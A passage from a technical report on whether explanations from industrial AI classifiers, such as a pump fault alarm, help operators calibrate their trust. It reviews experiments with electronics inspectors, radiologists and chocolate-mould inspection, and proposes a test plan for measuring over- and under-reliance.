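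The pump's classifier needs a similar repair if its false alarms come from the new running speed. Engineers can add readings from healthy pumps at that speed and retrain it, but the classifier may then learn to accept strong vibration in general and stop reporting worn bearings. To check for this, they should replay the ten recorded bearing failures as well as the false alarms, and repeat the contract's 63 fault tests at both speeds. No bearing has yet failed at the new speed, so even perfect results would leave the most important case, a real failure at that speed, untested. Until one occurs, a technician with a handheld meter should keep checking the pumps that run at that speed, whether or not the classifier raises an alarm.

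## Testing whether explanations lead operators to trust the right decisions

Retraining won't remove all of the pump classifier's mistakes, so the operator still has to decide for each alarm whether to act on the classifier's output. An explanation should help her follow the right outputs and overrule the wrong ones. Faithfulness tests can't show whether it does, because they don't involve operators. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, notes that automated scores for heatmaps typically diverge from the results of studies in which people use the heatmaps.

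### Why more trust is the wrong target

More trust in an AI system helps only if operators trusted it too little before. If the pump is running at its new speed, an operator who trusts the classifier more will act on more false alarms. Suppliers and researchers often promise that explanations will build trust. *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) presents explainability as a way to make manufacturing AI trusted, although it leaves studies with operators outside its scope.

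Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, propose calibrated trust as a better target, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. They use "resolution" to describe how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the classifier catches 95% of faults at the old speed and 60% at the new one, but the operator trusts it almost equally at both, her trust has poor resolution. Trust can also be more or less specific. She might trust the vibration reading but not the temperature reading, or trust the classifier only until someone updates it.

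Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what the operator does. For a plant, calibrated trust means reliance that matches the system's reliability, which only a record of decisions can show. A questionnaire measures stated trust, which may be quite different from reliance. An operator may say she distrusts the classifier and still follow nearly every alarm, because checking one takes twenty minutes and she has others waiting. Müller found that heatmaps often increased reported trust without improving people's decisions.

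### An invented test of 200 decisions

Suppose a plant tests the pump's screen with 200 of the classifier's yes-or-no decisions about whether a pump is failing, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. Operators judge the cases in two separate sessions, once without explanations and once with them.

| | Right outputs followed | Right outputs overruled | Wrong outputs followed | Wrong outputs overruled | Correct decisions |
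|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 162 | 18 | 14 | 6 | 168 (84%) |
| With explanations | 171 | 9 | 16 | 4 | 175 (87.5%) |

Under-reliance, the share of right outputs that operators overrule, falls from 10% to 5%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that they follow, rises from 70% to 80%. A supplier could truthfully advertise a gain of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy even though operators now catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

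The operators mainly became more willing to agree. They followed 176 outputs without explanations and 187 with them. Signal detection theory measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart, separately from how readily they say yes:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right outputs followed}) - z(\text{share of wrong outputs followed})$$

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The result is 0.76 without explanations and 0.80 with them, so the operators were hardly better at telling right outputs from wrong ones when they had explanations.

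With explanations, operators overruled nine fewer right outputs but followed two more wrong ones. The explanations therefore save money only if following a wrong output costs less than 4.5 times as much as overruling a right one. If most of the wrong outputs are missed bearing failures, following one probably costs much more than that.

The trade also depends on how often the classifier is right. If a is the share of right outputs, U is under-reliance and O is over-reliance, then:

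$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-U) + (1-a)(1-O)$$

With the rates above, explanations improve operators' accuracy only while the classifier is right more than two-thirds of the time. If drift lowers the classifier's accuracy to 60%, operators are right 66% of the time without explanations and 65% with them. Explanations that helped in testing could therefore make decisions worse after the classifier deteriorates, unless operators notice and rely on it less.

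An operator who followed every output would have made 180 correct decisions, more than either result in the table. When the model is more accurate than its operator, the operator can therefore score higher by agreeing blindly, so a plant has to report over-reliance separately from accuracy.

### Heatmaps for electronics inspectors

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant test of explanations with factory staff. The three researchers behind the chip-factory experiment in Lenzburg also worked on this study. The participants were 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, with an average of 13.8 years of experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, which gave 9,600 assessments in total.

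Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where a defect might be. The workers knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often it did.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
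| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected, so a worker who approved everything would score 50%. The 7.7-point difference was statistically significant, but the small difference in time was not.

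This is strong evidence that heatmaps can help, because the workers were experienced, the task copied their real job, and the comparison was with the same AI without explanations. The evidence about over-reliance is weaker. The figures for the AI alone imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and rejecting three good boards. The percentages fit groups of 22 workers without heatmaps and 26 with them. If those were the group sizes, the workers without heatmaps followed a wrong output 15 times out of 110, and the workers with heatmaps did so 4 times out of 130. All 240 judgements concerned the same five images, so another five might have given a different result.

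Nearly all of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer correct outputs. The average worker overruled about 13 without heatmaps and about three with them. Heatmaps also reduced the number of wrong outputs each worker followed, but only by about 0.5 on average. Telling workers that the AI was right on 195 of the 200 boards might have achieved some of this improvement without heatmaps, but the experiment didn't test that.

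Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 X-ray images. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, and the share of correct AI outputs they followed from 72.4% to 82.1%. But the share of wrong outputs they overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%, so over-reliance increased even though overall performance improved, as in the invented pump test.

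### Misplaced highlights in a chocolate factory

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool. Participants saw photographs of chocolate moulds that held 81 bars. For each photograph, they first read whether an AI had classified the mould as faulty, then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In one part of the session, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes, including putting the box around the wrong bar.

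The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the second experiment, which used only fractures, the type of fault people had found hardest to see.

| What the AI did | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault and marked it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault but marked an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Passed an intact mould | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Missed a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
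| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the top two rows were statistically significant. The first experiment, which mixed easier and harder faults, showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Misplaced boxes raised errors from 17.2% to 27.4%, and correct ones lowered them from 19.3% to 5.0%.

When the box marked an intact bar, the AI's verdict was still right, so accepting it blindly would have given the correct answer. Many participants instead checked the marked bar, saw nothing wrong and concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye tracking supports this account. In the second experiment, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds with a misplaced box and 2.6 seconds without one, and they looked at the real fault in 54% and 75% of cases, respectively. Müller and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance, so the harm came from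 people rejecting a right decision because its explanation was wrong.

Across all cases, the boxes still reduced the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. For moulds that the AI correctly called faulty, a correct box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. At those rates, boxes would reduce errors overall as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced. The real limit could be quite different, because people who often saw misplaced boxes would probably start to ignore the boxes.

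For the pump, the equivalent mistake is an alarm about a worn bearing with motor current given as the reason. The operator checks the current, finds it normal and dismisses the alarm.

### Why the results differ

In both the electronics and chocolate experiments, people made fewer mistakes overall with explanations, so the studies agree more than they first appear to. The table shows all the results on the same two measures, calculated from the published figures.

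| Participants | Under-reliance, without → with explanations | Over-reliance, without → with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics workers | 6.5% → 1.4% | 13.6% → 3.1% |
| Radiologists | 27.6% → 17.9% | 42.3% → 49.2% |
| Chocolate, first experiment | 14% → 7% | 16% → 17% |
| Chocolate, second experiment | 24% → 9% | 26% → 29% |

Under-reliance fell in every experiment, but over-reliance fell clearly only among the electronics workers.

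Their experience can't account for much of the overall benefit, even though the chocolate experiments mostly used young people with no background in quality control. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the electronics task with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. The radiologists were experts too, and they caught fewer wrong outputs with heatmaps than without them.

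The difference between the tasks probably matters more. The electronics workers had about ten seconds per board and a picture of a good board beside it. They overruled most wrong outputs even without a heatmap, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to see. Participants in the chocolate task had about five seconds to search 81 bars for a small crack, which made it tempting to check only the marked bar.

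The AI's verdict was wrong for 2.5% of the circuit boards and 20% of the chocolate cases. In another 10% of the chocolate cases, the verdict was right but the box was misplaced. Senoner and colleagues used heatmaps from a working model and didn't deliberately include wrong ones, so their experiment couldn't measure the effect of a bad explanation.

Neither measure separates reliance on the AI from a participant's own mistakes. Someone who passes a cracked mould after the AI has missed the crack may have relied on the AI, or may have searched carefully and missed it too. To tell the two apart, a tester can ask for the participant's own judgement first, then show the AI's output and count how often the participant changes their mind.

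### What reviews and re-analyses found

Müller reviewed 68 studies of people working with saliency maps, the heatmaps that explain image classifiers. The review includes neither of the factory experiments, because it excluded simulated AI and its literature search took place in February 2024, before the electronics paper appeared. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 reported a benefit, 14 a drawback and 33 no effect. These add up to more than 47 because some studies reported several results.

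How much heatmaps helped depended heavily on the task. They most consistently helped people find out that a model had learned the wrong thing, which is the task of the engineer who suspects that the bottle-cap model responds to the conveyor belt. They rarely helped people classify images, and did so only when the AI was right, which is close to what happened with the radiologists. People using heatmaps also usually did no better than the AI alone.

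Poor heatmaps were only slightly more harmful than good ones in the studies reviewed, but misplaced boxes were very harmful in the chocolate experiments. This may be because a sharp box around one bar directs attention more strongly than a blurred patch of colour. Most of the evidence comes from people unlike plant operators. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople, and about 9% used experts in the subject of the images. Only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis.

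*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined results from studies of classification tasks. People performed better with the support of explained AI, but the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made almost no difference, and the measured effect varied with a study's risk of bias. A supplier who compares explained AI with no AI will therefore credit the explanation with a benefit that comes mostly from the AI's output.

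*Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people across 16 types of explained AI and compared them with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person settles disagreements. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain AI advice, while independent judgement raised accuracy by three percentage points. An inspection line could adopt this procedure fairly easily. It suits the pump less well, because the operator usually looks at the pump in response to the alarm.

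These studies don't show what would happen with three sensor readings, since most used images or text. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports insufficient evidence on whether attributions make people more accurate, particularly for tabular data, the closest match to the pump's readings.

### Predicting a hidden forecast

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, also tested whether the 14 control-room operators who tried the copper and pulp dashboard understood the model. The researchers covered the model's forecast with a piece of paper and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations. A person who knows what drives the model should be able to do this.

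Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six copper operators used the explanations as intended, though the paper elsewhere gives the group sizes as six and eight. The others predicted the process from the sensors they normally watch. All eight copper operators had trouble finding the right information, and follow-up questions showed that the dashboard left out sensors they usually consult. This is useful to a designer, but it is little evidence of whether the operators understood the model.

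An experienced operator can also pass this test without understanding the model, because anyone who correctly predicts the process will match a forecast that is right. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing right and wrong forecasts in the test. If the model wrongly forecasts a rise, an operator who understands it should predict that forecast even if she expects the process to fall. The study didn't measure how often operators would have acted on wrong forecasts, so it can't show whether their reliance was calibrated.

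### A test plan for the pump alarm

The plan below assumes a plant with 25 operators and either a simulator or a room with copies of the control-room screens. The test needs one of these because inserting false outputs in the live plant would be dangerous. The numbers are invented.

1. Start with a pilot that has no explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends this because it shows what people can already do and which information would add most. If operators already catch nearly every wrong output, an explanation has little left to improve.
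2. Compare three versions of the screen: the output alone, the output with a confidence score, and the output with an explanation. Every operator uses all three, in varying order and with different cases. The confidence score has to come from counted results, not from the classifier's own output.
3. Include wrong outputs and wrong explanations in the proportions shown in the next table. Tell the operators that both will occur, but not how often.
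4. Record each decision, the time it took and which trends the operator opened. On a sample of cases, ask for her own judgement before the output appears.
5. After each version, ask about workload and trust, and compare the stated trust with what she did.
6. Repeat the test after three months of use and again after a year.

| Case | Number per version | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
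| Right output, right explanation | 36 | Worn bearing, screen names vibration | Follow |
| Right output, wrong explanation | 12 | Worn bearing, screen names motor current | Follow |
| Missed fault | 6 | Worn bearing, stuck vibration sensor, output "normal" | Overrule |
| False alarm | 6 | Healthy pump at its new speed, output "alarm" | Overrule |

In the versions without explanations, the second-row cases appear just as correct outputs, which gives the tester a baseline for comparison. Müller and colleagues used the same approach.

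The plan needs many wrong outputs because small samples can't reveal a change in over-reliance. In the invented test, the difference between 14 and 16 out of 20 could easily be due to chance. A tester needs about 290 wrong outputs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%. With 25 operators and 12 wrong outputs each, the plant gets 300, and the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points. The calculation assumes the decisions are independent, so the test should use many different wrong outputs instead of showing everyone the same twelve.

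The full test requires 180 decisions per operator, which take 90 minutes at 30 seconds each and are best split into two sessions. Operators who see the classifier fail in one case out of five will become warier than they would be at work, so over-reliance is probably higher in the real control room than in the test. In the later rounds, hiding one or two wrong outputs in a long, otherwise ordinary training shift can partly correct for this.

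The confidence score belongs in the test because it is easy to produce and might calibrate the operator's trust as well as an explanation does. In the studies that Müller reviewed, adding heatmaps to a score sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and occasionally did harm. In one of them, heatmaps led people to agree with the AI more when its confidence was low and less when its confidence was high. If the pump's explanation works no better than a score such as "technicians found a fault after 7 of the last 10 alarms like this one", the plant may still want the explanation for technicians, but not to calibrate the operator's trust.

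Time and workload measurements can be ambiguous. Boxes made participants in the chocolate study faster partly because they searched less, which also made them miss faults. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) measured the brain activity of 21 controllers and trainees. Heatmaps reduced their mental workload and made them more willing to use the system. An operator who has stopped checking would also show a low workload, so the plant should interpret these measurements alongside the over-reliance rate.

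The plant should set its pass criteria before the test. For example, it might require that explanations reduce under-reliance without increasing the number of missed faults, and that operators follow at least 90% of correct outputs that come with a wrong explanation.

### When operators stop practising

The electronics and chocolate experiments each took an hour or less per person, so they can't show how using explanations for years affects operators. Ahangar and colleagues warn that people who rely too much on AI may lose practical skills and then struggle in unfamiliar situations, but they cite other research for this and don't test it themselves.

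The concern is reasonable for the pump, because an operator who reads "vibration" on the screen every time has less reason to compare the trends herself. She will need that skill when a stuck sensor stops the alarm from sounding. The shorter searches in the chocolate experiments show how a loss of skill could begin, but not that it would last.

Explanations can also help people learn to make diagnoses themselves. Müller found that trainees consistently benefited from seeing heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart, and they did better in a later test. The benefit may depend on the order. A trainee who makes her own diagnosis before seeing the explanation gets practice and a correction, while one who sees the explanation first may only learn to agree with it.

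A plant can measure how much diagnostic skill operators lose by including 20 cases with the classifier switched off in each round of the test plan. If operators averaged 16 correct diagnoses before the system was installed and 12 a year later, they need regular practice without it. An average over 25 operators is precise enough to show such a drop, but a single operator's score could fall from 16 to 12 by chance.

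### What else builds trust

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on information about how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. An explanation mainly covers how the automation works.

Performance is the hardest of these for an operator to judge from experience. Suppose the forty pumps raise 60 alarms a year, 70% of them real, and five shift teams share them equally, so each operator sees about 12. Between 5 and 11 of those 12 could be real by chance alone, so one operator may conclude that the classifier is mostly wrong and another that it is nearly perfect. The plant can correct both impressions by publishing the results of all alarms for each running speed.

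Müller and colleagues cite research in which aids that were right less than about 70% of the time tended to stop helping, while highly reliable ones led people to miss more of the rare errors. If a supplier improves the classifier from 90% to 99% right, operators will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, which makes an independent safeguard, such as a temperature switch that stops the pump, more valuable.

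Control also makes people more willing to use a system. Senoner and colleagues cite earlier work in which letting people modify an algorithm or add their own forecasts made them less averse to it. The Boxberg operators also insisted that the AI should alert them and leave the action to them. But control improves decisions only if people use it well. The electronics workers who saw only a score were free to overrule the AI, and their balanced accuracy was seven points lower than the AI's alone. A plant that gives operators more control should tell them afterwards how each overruled alarm turned out, so they can learn when to overrule the AI.
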